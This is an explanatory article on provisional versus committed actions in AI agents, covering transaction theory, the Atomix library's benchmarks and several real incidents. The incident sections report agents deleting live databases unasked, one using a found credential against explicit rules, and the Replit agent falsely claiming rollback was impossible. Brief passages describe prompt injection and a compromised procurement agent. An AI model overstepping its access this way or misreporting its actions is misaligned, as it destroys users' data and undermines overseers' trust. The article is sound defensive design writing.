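# Fast untrusted execution and slow verifiable commitment in AI agents

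## Provisional action and commitment: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary software carries out the decision. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as one or more generative models combined with "scaffolding software" that gives them tools to act with. A tool call is a single use of such a tool. The model writes the name of a function and its inputs, for instance a database query or a payment order, and the scaffolding runs the function. An effect is a lasting change that the call makes outside the agent. Deleting a file or sending an email has an effect, while looking up a price does not.

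In most agent software, an effect becomes final by default. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that common orchestrators (the programs that run an agent's steps in order) make an effect final as soon as the tool call returns. If a later step fails, the earlier ones have already changed the world. The alternative is to split the system into two layers. In the provisional layer, the agent's actions run immediately, but the system can still discard or undo them. The commitment layer checks an action before making it final and records it.

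Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. An invoice for $4,200 arrives by email. Within seconds, the agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order, adds a draft entry to the accounts and writes a payment order for the bank. None of this binds anyone yet, because the payment order goes into a queue that the agent can add to but cannot release orders from. Holding an outgoing action in a queue is called staging. A separate component, the verifier, then compares the account number on the invoice with the one on file, compares the amount with the purchase order, and checks whether the invoice has already been paid. If all three checks pass, the verifier writes a log entry and releases the order. That release is the commit, the moment when an effect becomes lasting or visible outside the system and can no longer be undone automatically. Settlement follows when the bank moves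 the money, and the payment reaches finality once the bank's rules no longer allow a reversal.

Before the commit, the system can undo a mistake by rollback, which restores the earlier state. After the commit, the company needs compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund from the supplier. Some effects are irreversible because neither remedy works, such as when the supplier has read an email from the agent saying that the money is on its way. The check takes time, so the design applies it only to steps that will last. The agent can misread the invoice and start over three times before anything reaches the bank.

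### What "untrusted" covers

Calling the agent untrusted means that the guarantee must not depend on the agent behaving correctly. "No money goes to an account that is not on file" has to hold even when the model misreads a digit, is manipulated by text it reads (prompt injection), or acts against its instructions with no outsider involved. In a prompt injection, the invoice might contain a notice to the agent that the supplier has changed banks. NIST takes a similarly broad view, listing adversarial data, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still pursue the wrong objective.

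The second case closely resembles a hypothetical scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under the agent's identity.

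A small real incident illustrates the third case. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that changed a gym-booking system to reserve classes earlier or later than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse.

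If the guarantee cannot rest on the model, it rests on the trusted core, meaning the components that must work correctly whatever the agent does. In the invoice example, these include the queue, the verifier, the log and the bank password. An agent that holds the password can pay without going through the queue, which makes the check useless. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that every call with an effect passes through their software. The supplier file is easier to overlook but also belongs to the core, because an agent that can edit the account number on file can make a fraudulent invoice match.

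### What databases had already worked out

Most of the techniques for the two layers come from database research of the 1970s and 1980s, starting with the transaction, a group of actions that the system treats as one unit. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, derived the idea from contract law and gave it three properties. Atomicity means that either all of the actions happen or none do, consistency means that the result obeys the system's rules, and durability means that a committed result survives failures. Later writers added isolation, which means that transactions running at the same time do not disturb one another, to form the acronym ACID. Gray had already given the reason for isolation. If a second transaction reads uncommitted results from the first and commits based on them, undoing the first would require undoing the second, which has already committed. The first transaction's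 results therefore have to stay hidden until it commits.

Gray also saw that some actions, such as dispensing cash or moving an airplane wing, do not fit the scheme because nobody can undo them. Gray called these actions "real", and his rule was to defer them until the transaction commits. The staged payment order follows that rule, and so do the more detailed effect classes in Atomix.

Undoing a change requires a record of the earlier state. A write-ahead log provides this record because the system writes each intended change to durable storage before making it. In Gray's account, each entry holds the old and new values, so the system can run the log backwards to undo an unfinished transaction or forwards to rebuild lost data. The transaction commits when the system writes a "commit" entry. For deferred actions, the log also serves as a to-do list, with each item numbered so that the system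 can restart after a crash and skip the items it has already done. Without the numbers, a crash at the wrong moment could cause the system to pay the supplier twice. The log is designed for recovery, however, and whoever runs the database can edit it. Making a log tamper-evident, so that outsiders can detect later changes or deletions, requires additional mechanisms.

A harder problem arises when the transaction spans several systems, such as the accounts database and a payment service, and both must commit or neither. The standard answer is two-phase commit, in which a coordinator collects votes:

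1. The coordinator asks every participant to prepare.
2. Each participant votes yes or aborts. A yes vote is a promise to commit later if told to, so the participant first writes it to durable storage; *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a "pre-commit" entry in the transaction log.
3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator records the decision and tells all participants to commit. A single refusal, or too long a silence, aborts the transaction for everyone.

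Gray compared this to a wedding, where the minister asks both parties before pronouncing them married. According to *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004), the usual form takes 3N − 1 messages for N participants, so five for the database and the payment service. But if the coordinator fails after everyone has voted yes, the participants cannot tell whether the transaction committed and have to wait until the coordinator is repaired. Gray and Lamport's protocol uses 2F + 1 coordinators and keeps going as long as F + 1 of them work.

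The more serious limit for agents is that both protocols, in Gray and Lamport's model, assume a failed participant stops and never acts incorrectly. An untrusted agent may well act incorrectly, and either protocol would accept its false yes vote. The agent can therefore propose a transaction, but the votes have to come from the trusted core.

Two-phase commit also needs participants that support a prepare step, and many outside services offer only a call that takes effect immediately. Long tasks are a problem too, because a transaction that stays open for hours keeps others waiting. To avoid this wait, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed in *Sagas* the saga, a long transaction split into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn, each of which commits on its own. Each step Ti has a compensating step Ci. If step four fails, the system runs C3, C2 and C1, in that order. The database guarantees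 that either the whole sequence completes or the compensating steps amend the partial run.

This guarantee is weaker than atomicity, because other people can see and act on each step before the saga ends. Gray had illustrated the same difficulty with a travel agent whose customer cancels after the airline and the hotel have confirmed. Each company has already finished its booking transaction, so the travel agent can only cancel it by running another one. Compensation may also leave traces, such as a cancellation fee or two lines on a bank statement. For cases with no good compensating step, Gray suggested that the system might just send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this".

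*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga to language-model agents. The model generates the compensating steps, which a programmer writes in advance in a classical saga, and a separate validation agent inspects outputs before they are committed. Chang and Geng defend this separation partly with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which are about what formal systems can prove and have little bearing on whether a model notices its own mistakes. The experiments they cite, in which models often fail to correct their own deeper errors, are better support. But if the validator is another language model, the text that misled the first model may mislead it too.

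The last borrowed idea, optimistic concurrency control, comes closest to the two layers as a whole. Databases usually prevent conflicts with locks: a transaction reserves the records it uses, and others wait. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, observed that most of this waiting is unnecessary. If two processes each pick one of n records at random, they need a lock only about once in every n transactions. Under the optimistic method, a transaction first works on private copies without locks. The copies replace the originals only after the transaction has finished and the system has validated it. In the simplest version, the system checks whether the transaction read any records that other transactions have changed since it began. If it did, the system discards the work and restarts the transaction. If the same transaction keeps failing, the system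 locks the whole database and lets it finish.

This validation checks that the facts behind a decision still hold. If someone corrects the supplier's account number while the invoice agent is working, the lists overlap and the agent has to read the record again. Kung and Robinson's simplest version also runs the validation and the write as one uninterrupted step, so nothing can change in between. An agent system can seldom do this when the final action happens at a bank or an airline, so the facts can change after the check but before the commit. The time between the two is the check-to-commit gap. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an extreme case in which a system checks permissions only once, at startup, and an attacker later exploits the stale approval.

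### Three meanings of "verifiable"

Nearly every system described as verifiable uses two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given document, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Tamper-evident logs use both, often with Merkle trees, which are built from hashes of hashes.

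"Verifiable" is used in several senses. Sometimes it means that another party can re-run the computation. Given the same model, input and settings, a second machine should produce the same payment order, and a different result exposes a fault or fraud. This requires a setup in which the model always gives the same output for the same input, and the old model must remain available. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) notes that changes to models and prompts make such replays difficult. Its design lets the agent choose its steps and puts conditions on the outcome it commits.

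That is closer to another meaning, in which a verifier can test the action against a rule. The verifier checks only whether the payment amount is within the purchase order and the account is on file, regardless of how the agent arrived at the payment order. In *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents that use tools, the test covers the user's current intent, the agent's authority, and policy. Authority and policy are fairly easy to write as rules, but intent is much harder because the user may never have stated it in full.

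People also call a system verifiable when an outsider can audit its record. The auditor can establish what happened, in what order and under whose key, and can tell if someone has altered the record since. But this may reveal little. The hypothetical procurement agent's log was accurate but misleading, because the attacker had acted through the agent.

A system can be verifiable in all these ways and still pay a bill it should not have paid. For example, a genuine supplier might send an invoice for work that was never done, with a purchase order that a careless manager approved. Running the model again would produce the same payment order, the account and the amount would pass every rule, and the log would be complete. Mohammadi and colleagues explicitly acknowledge this limit in their system, which determines when an effect may settle but relies on an optional check supplied by the user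 to judge whether the action makes sense.

### A pattern without a settled name

Database researchers, software operations teams and the builders of blockchain markets each arrived at this arrangement independently. Operations teams release a new version of a program to a small share of users first, then widen the release or withdraw it. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, which makes writing to it slow and costly. Some exchanges therefore match trades on ordinary servers and use the blockchain only to settle them. Other blockchain systems publish a provisional result and give anyone a fixed period, called a challenge window, to dispute it before it becomes final.

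Researchers working on agents have not yet agreed on a term. Mohammadi and colleagues use "transactional settlement", and Sun and colleagues use "agentic transactions". *MemTX* (2026) uses "belief commit" because it commits entries in the agent's memory. In its running example, a refund call stays blocked while the agent's belief that the customer qualifies is still tentative.

The borrowed terms can also suggest stronger guarantees than a system provides. *VST* (2026), on agents that search for trading signals, uses two of them in a weaker sense than a database engineer would expect, but states their limits unusually clearly. Its "atomic commit" installs a new state only after four checks have passed, but does not cover a crash during installation. Its "exact rollback" is a best effort over the data that the system tracks.

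*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers, especially for external effects such as payments and deletions. If an agent takes an irreversible action because of a record that later turns out to be poisoned, the operators of most of these systems have no defined list of decisions to repair. NIST asked in its notice how far developers had progressed in undoing unwanted actions. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the Technology Policy Institute's review of the replies, lists a deterministic enforcement layer and runtime monitoring with rollback among the most frequent requests.

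## Coding agents that deleted production data

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A few days later, Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

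The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the live system. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, which works as a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, without realizing that it could also delete data. The agent used it to send Railway a single request with the command `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume. That volume held the production data, which customers depend on, and Railway's system deleted it immediately. By Crane's count, this took nine seconds.

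The backups disappeared along with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day compensating for the loss by hand, helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment service kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On April 27, too late for Saturday's customers, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

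### Final on arrival

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. By that account, it had acted as if it were on a provisional layer. A model's explanation is weak evidence, because the model generates it in answer to a question and it may not match what produced the call. But the design was at fault whatever the agent assumed. Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, checked only that the token was valid before running the command, and the deletion became final as soon as it was committed.

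Abdelwahab points out that automated scripts had long relied on this arrangement. It is reasonable for scripts because a person has usually written and tested them before they run. An agent writes its request on the spot, so no one has reviewed it beforehand.

Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing a project, had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The API skipped this delay, and Railway's staff knew it. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer with two conflicting volumes used the same command and deleted the wrong one. The customer asked for any surviving copy in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), and an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The post does not mention an agent, which suggests that people can make the same mistake. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that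 the command permanently deletes the volume and all its data, but the PocketOS agent, by its own account, had not read the documentation.

Instructions also failed to prevent the deletion. According to Crane, Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them, and the agent quoted one of these rules afterwards. Such rules work only if the model follows them, and the model is the one component that the design is supposed not to trust. The token should have been kept in the trusted core, like the bank password in the invoice example, but it was in a file that the agent could open.

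### Where the accounts conflict

Crane and Abdelwahab quote the same request and agree that the token worked across the whole account, but they disagree about why. Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could already be limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that the creation page did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. However, those limits concern where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions permissions for particular kinds of action only for third-party apps that log in on a user's behalf, so a token for managing the live site's domains could probably still have deleted the live database.

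Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane writes that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one deletion destroyed both. By February 2026, Railway had listed as a caveat in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway separately keeps offsite copies in case of disasters such as a data center failure. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used to restore PocketOS's data. PocketOS had no access to either copy, so recovery depended on Railway's engineers. The customer who had made the same mistake on April 13 was not offered a recovery in that thread.

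Some retellings get basic facts wrong. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found and used an AWS key, a credential for Amazon's cloud service, but both parties to the incident describe a Railway token. Only Crane claims that Cursor's advertised protections against destructive commands failed. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

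### Other live databases taken for disposable ones

A better-known deletion had happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service that lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had been building there for nine days when the agent deleted a database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. At the time, Replit apps used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr had not realized, so the agent had no provisional layer and ran every experiment on the live records.

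The agent then told the user that rollback was impossible. This was false, and SaaStr eventually got its data back. SaaStr interprets the episode as an attempt to conceal the deletion. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent did not have access to the right internal documentation. In either case, a user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed, so recovery instructions have to come from somewhere other than the agent that caused the damage.

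In the July 2026 case, an agent erased a live database with a command meant for comparing database structures. The account rests on one developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix problems. The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in line with a program's code, to compare two versions of that structure. For this, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

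Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated set of files. Two tables disappeared because the old files did not include them. Users, reviews, ratings and nearly 130 entries about software tools were lost, and backups and other sources restored only part of the content. The agent itself stopped and reported the damage. A filter that looked for words such as "delete" or "drop" in the agent's commands could easily have missed the deletion, since Prisma was working as designed and emptied the tables internally.

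In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reported a similar mix-up on a personal computer, where the model mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. In all these cases, only names and settings distinguished disposable data from live data, and nothing in the system enforced that distinction for the credentials the agent was using.

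### What the providers changed

Railway's main fix, announced on May 1 in *Changelog #0288* (2026), was to extend the 48-hour delay to the API. Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays deleting backups too. These delays would almost certainly have saved PocketOS's data, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But they add no check on the request, so the same call with the same token would still delete the data unless somebody noticed in time. If an agent deleted a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours would run out before anyone returned to work on Monday. Preventing the deletion would require a narrower token, human approval, or a system such as Atomix that holds the call until a check has passed.

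The delay also doesn't help when the volume survives but its contents are lost. In September 2026, another Railway customer, pernorrgren, reported in *Volume data loss* that every core table of a live app was empty. The cause is unknown, and the post does not mention an agent. Railway's support bot replied that the volume was healthy and that the company could not recover data lost this way, because the customer had never turned on backups. The emptied tables in the Prisma case were the same kind of loss.

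Point-in-time recovery is better suited to such losses. Railway listed it for Postgres, a widely used database program, on May 15, 2026. The system continuously copies the write-ahead log to separate storage. To restore the database, it loads an older full copy and replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as the minute before an agent emptied the tables. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* gives a window of roughly four weeks. The restored version appears as a new database beside the original, so the customer can compare the two before switching over. But the customer has to turn the feature on beforehand, and it cannot restore the database to a time before the first full copy.

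Replit made a more fundamental change by giving each app separate development and production databases. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was in beta shortly after the incident and due to reach all users within weeks. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a temporary copy of production, and waits for approval. This divides the system into two layers and would have prevented the SaaStr deletion.

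Replit's protection still leaves some gaps. A user can approve a harmful change, and some are easy to overlook. For example, if the user renames a table and does not confirm the rename when publishing, Replit drops the data in it. The protection also covers only the production database that Replit manages. An app may instead use an outside database whose password the user has added, and an agent that gets this password could do much the same damage as the one in the Prisma case. Some copied apps on Replit's older system also kept sharing a database with the original app until the company shut those databases down on June 8, 2026.

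### What checkpoints restore

Coding tools also offer checkpoints, which are automatic snapshots that let a user return a project to an earlier state. Their coverage varies widely. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a checkpoint records only the changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Anthropic warns that rewinding does not restore a file the agent deleted with a shell command. In 2025, Cursor described its checkpoints as local snapshots of the agent's changes to the code. One user complained in the bug report *Agent wipes files; not recoverable through Agent Checkpoints* that Cursor's checkpoints had failed to capture even a change to local files.

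Neither kind would have helped PocketOS. The agent sent its request from a shell to another company's server. Restoring a checkpoint would have reverted the source code but left the volume deleted. The same is true of any remote service an agent can call, unless that service has its own undo function.

Some providers let users roll back the database along with the code. Neon, a database company, describes a design that saves a database snapshot every time the agent changes the app. Code and data can then be rolled back together, which matters because old code often fails on a newer database structure. Replit's checkpoints also capture database contents, but *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. The user can choose to include the development database, while restoring the production database is a separate procedure. This caution is justified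 because rolling back live data would also erase whatever customers had entered since the checkpoint.

### Keeping the undo copy out of reach

Backups must be stored where the agent can't destroy them with any credential it could find, including those it wasn't given. PocketOS, for example, never assigned the domain token to the agent.

Storing the backup on a different disk solves only part of the problem. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes backups stored independently of the volume, which a customer can restore after losing the original. That would have protected PocketOS against the single call that deleted its volume. But Railway's API also has a command for deleting a backup, and if the same token works for both commands, an agent trying to clean up could delete the backup with one more request.

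Railway's current guide gets this only half right. It still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and it recommends scheduled exports to separate storage as the only copies that survive the deletion of a volume or project. But its worked example creates that storage inside the same project, where an account-wide token could presumably delete it too. The guide also suggests that the export script remove old copies, so the script's key can delete as well as write. It would be safer to keep the exports in a different account, use a key that can add files but not overwrite or remove them, and leave the cleanup to a program the agent cannot reach.

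The copy also has to be recent. PocketOS had a copy that survived the deletion, but restoring it left the company without three months of bookings until Railway found the rest of the data. Railway advises customers to practice a restore and record how long it took and how old the copy was.

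## Atomix: holding tool calls until they may settle

The destructive calls in the previous section had final effects as soon as they arrived. Atomix separates a call from its final effect without requiring any change to the tools. Mohammadi and colleagues released it in February 2026 as a Python library of about 2,000 lines that sits between an agent's orchestrator and its tools. Atomix either runs a call immediately or holds it, and later settles a group of calls together.

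Settling a group safely requires knowing which effects must become final together and whether any earlier work that conflicts with them is unfinished. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that the usual remedies mix these up. For example, a lock around a whole workflow keeps conflicting work out but also makes unrelated work wait.

### From call to commit

Every tool needs an adapter, a short piece of code in which a developer describes the tool to Atomix. The adapter gives the scope of each call, the resources it reads or changes, such as one customer's order or one file. It also gives an effect class, which determines whether Atomix runs the call at once or holds it. Each call gets an idempotency key from the adapter, a label that stays the same when software repeats a request, so that the repeat has no second effect. The adapter also names the call's compensating action, if there is one. The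 orchestrator gives each call an epoch, a number that fixes its place in the order of work.

A transaction then goes through four stages:

1. Execute. The agent makes its calls, and Atomix records the scope and epoch of each. It also notes the current version number of every resource involved, which goes up by one whenever a transaction that changes the resource commits.
2. Seal. Once the unit of work is complete, Atomix closes the list of calls. The highest epoch on the list becomes the epoch of the whole transaction. If a tool produces another read or effect after this point, Atomix aborts the transaction.
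3. Check the frontiers. Atomix keeps a number called a frontier for each resource. If an order's frontier stands at 8, every transaction on that order with an epoch below 8 has already committed or aborted.
4. Settle or abort. Atomix compares the version numbers from stage 1 with the current ones and runs an optional check supplied by the user. If both are in order, it releases the held calls. Otherwise it aborts.

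A sealed transaction T may commit only when the frontier F(r) of every resource r it touched has reached the transaction's epoch e(T), that is, when F(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in T's scopes. Because a frontier depends only on transactions with lower epochs, no transaction waits for itself.

The idea of a frontier comes from stream processing, where programs handle an endless flow of records that may arrive out of order. *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020) compares a frontier to a low-water mark, which shows the oldest work still pending. Atomix tracks tool calls in the same way.

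The rule works only on a sealed transaction, because an open one could still touch a resource that nobody has checked. Even when the frontier shows that earlier transactions have finished, the sealed transaction may have read a record before they changed it. Comparing version numbers detects the outdated read, much like the validation step in optimistic concurrency control.

### Effect classes

Atomix treats a call according to what could be done about it afterwards:

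| Effect class | Example | When the agent makes the call | At commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | Runs at once | Becomes final | Atomix runs the compensating action |
| Bufferable | Entry in an expense sheet | Atomix holds it | Runs | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email | Atomix holds it behind a gate | Runs | Atomix discards it |

Atomix also immediately runs a further class of calls, those whose effects can be reversed at a cost, such as a booking with a cancellation fee. It holds bufferable and irreversible calls, which have nearly the same lifecycle. Holding a bufferable call is convenient because Atomix can drop it without a trace, while an irreversible call must wait because nothing can undo it.

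The agent gets only an acknowledgment for a held call, since the tool has not run yet. That is enough for a confirmation email, but not for a task that depends on what the call returns. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that negotiates for a user. The agent must send an offer to find out how the other side will respond, so the offer has to go out before the task is settled.

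### Booking a trip while the date changes

In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) constructs an example to show why the order of work matters. A flight-booking agent reads June 14 from a shared trip record and spends several seconds drafting its request. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to June 21 through another agent. The first agent then books June 14, even though no component has failed.

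Atomix could handle a version of this case as follows. The booking agent reads the trip record at epoch 5, reserves a flight at epoch 6 and a hotel at epoch 7, and writes a confirmation email to the traveler at epoch 8. Atomix makes both reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, and holds the email. The sealed transaction has epoch 8. But a second agent began changing the trip record at epoch 4 and has not finished, so the record's frontier cannot pass 4 and the email has to wait.

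Suppose the user decides to keep the original date and the second agent abandons its change. The orchestrator can then raise the trip record's frontier to 8. If the other resources' frontiers have also reached 8, Atomix checks the version numbers, finds that nothing has changed, accepts the two reservations as final and sends the email.

If the second agent commits the new date instead, the frontier still reaches 8, but the trip record's version number has gone up. The booking agent's read is stale, so Atomix aborts the transaction. It goes through the effects in reverse order, discarding the email and canceling the hotel and then the flight. It then schedules a retry that will read June 21. The traveler never receives an email with the wrong date. But the hotel and the airline have each processed a booking and a cancellation, and one of them may charge a fee.

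The outcome is less helpful if the date change starts after the booking, say at epoch 9. The commit rule then puts the booking first, so Atomix confirms June 14 and sends the email before the date changes. Each transaction was correct when it committed, but the traveler has a flight on the wrong day, and some agent has to notice this and rebook. The commit rule prevents an agent from acting on a record that earlier work has changed, but it does not protect against later changes.

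### Recovery from failed calls

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with simplified versions of several older methods, which they rebuilt in a common test program, so the results compare mechanisms rather than commercial products. Checkpoint replay restores a saved state of the workflow and runs the calls again. In try-confirm-cancel, each service first reserves something, then confirms or cancels the reservation. Another method combines locks with a write-ahead log and rollback.

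The recovery test used the retail part of tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests such as changes to an order. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, and the test program made each tool call fail with a set probability. A run was a clean success if the agent completed the task without leaving stray or duplicate effects. The first column of the table gives the results with 30% of calls failing, over 30 runs per method. The other two columns come from separate tests, described below.

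| Method | Clean success on tau-bench, 30% faults | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 | Clean runs under combined stress, 30% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 65% |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 200 | 25% |
| Sagas | 7% | 400 | 24% |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 7% | Not measured | 62% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 | 63% |
| Locks, log and rollback | 3% | 0 | 24% |
| No protection | 0% | 500 | 17% |

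Atomix's lead over checkpoint replay in the first column is too small to mean much. With 30 runs, the 95% confidence intervals are 37–75% for Atomix and 34–72% for checkpoint replay. Mohammadi and colleagues also ran both methods 114 times with 10% faults. Atomix scored 59% and checkpoint replay 54%, a difference that could easily be chance. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, the two methods tied at 37% with 30% faults. The gap between these two methods and the rest is much wider than the uncertainty.

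That gap depends on the kind of fault. A particularly difficult one is the lost reply, where the tool has done its work but the agent sees an error. When 10% of calls failed this way and there were no other faults, Atomix reached 63% task success, checkpoint replay 57%, and the other methods between 20% and 43%. When the only faults were duplicate deliveries, the unprotected agent did best with 73%, against 67% for Atomix. With 30 runs each, that reversal is probably noise, but it suggests that Atomix adds little to task success when nothing worse than an occasional duplicate happens.

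### Emails that should never leave

The second column of the table shows the clearest difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay. Mohammadi and colleagues ran a workflow that ended in an email and gave it one of five reasons to abort: a failed tool, a stale read, a timeout, a veto from the pre-commit check, or a losing branch, where the orchestrator had tried several alternatives and picked another. They ran each case 100 times and counted the emails that still reached a real mail receiver. They also ran 500 workflows that were supposed to send their email, and every method delivered all of them, so the gate was not simply blocking everything.

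Sagas let the email through in every case except the veto, because they send first and compensate later, and compensation can't remove an email from an inbox. Checkpoint replay failed after tool failures and timeouts because it sent the email again. Atomix had zero leaks, which follows almost directly from its design, since a call that never runs can't leak. The test confirms that the code works as designed under these five conditions.

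Try-confirm-cancel and the lock-based method also leaked nothing, after the researchers had written special handling for the email tool. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore base their case for Atomix partly on effort. An Atomix adapter takes about 17 lines per tool, compared with about 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the lock-based method. But Atomix also needs the most one-time code in the test program, with 500 lines compared with 115 for try-confirm-cancel and 168 for the lock-based method. For the 20 tools in the prototype, the total is roughly 840 lines for Atomix, 1,115 for try-confirm-cancel and 770 for the lock-based method. Atomix needs the least code only with about 26 or more tools. The better argument for Atomix is that neither alternative recovered well in the first test.

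The researchers then repeated the test with one wrong entry in an adapter, which gave the email tool the wrong effect class. Atomix leaked 300 of the 500 emails, nearly as many as a saga. These were all the emails from losing branches, stale reads and timeouts.

### Several agents and several problems at once

To test conflicts between agents, Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents work on the same order, some trying to cancel it and others to change its address. Without protection, the agents broke the order's rules almost five times per run, for instance by changing an order that another agent had just canceled. Atomix allowed no violations in 100 runs. A lock around the whole workflow was equally safe, but agents spent an average of 112 milliseconds waiting for it.

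Atomix avoided this waiting because each resource has its own frontier. When the researchers replaced these with a single frontier for the whole system, 64 agents working on unrelated orders each waited about 2.4 seconds per task. The reported waits include only the time an agent spends blocked, not the time spent redoing work whenever a read has gone stale. Removing either the version check or the record of what an agent had read brought the violations back to nearly five per run.

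In the combined test, shown in the last column of the table, four agents competed for two orders, suffered faults and sent an irreversible confirmation at the end. Atomix had the highest share of clean runs, but its lead over try-confirm-cancel and optimistic concurrency control was within the margin of error. In a smaller version with a real language model and 10% faults, try-confirm-cancel had 28 clean runs out of 30 and Atomix had 27. Checkpoint replay, which had matched Atomix on recovery alone, fell far behind because it kept resending confirmations. The evidence suggests that Atomix does reasonably well on every problem in the test, though for most of them an older method does equally well.

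Atomix itself adds about 8 microseconds per step, while a typical tool call takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Waiting for frontiers can take much longer. If an agent hangs, every later transaction on the same resource has to wait until the orchestrator stops waiting for that agent.

### What outsiders see before the commit

The gate does not cover reversible effects. In the travel example, the seat and the room become unavailable to others as soon as the agent reserves them, and another customer may have booked elsewhere by the time Atomix cancels. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who receives an offer and acts on it before the sender withdraws it. Compensation can retract the offer but cannot undo what the supplier did in response, so the only protection is to keep the effect hidden until it is certain.

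Their comparison of agent systems lists Atomix as covering effects that leave before the task is settled. This is accurate for held calls, but by their definition a reservation that runs at once is a premature effect. A developer who wants to prevent such reactions could label the reservation irreversible so that Atomix holds it, but the agent would then have no confirmed seat while it plans the rest of the trip.

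### Calls and mistakes that get past the gate

Atomix cannot control calls that bypass its adapters. An adapter around an official Railway tool, for example, would not have intercepted the PocketOS agent's deletion, because the agent issued it from a shell. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore recommend limiting each agent to the tools it needs.

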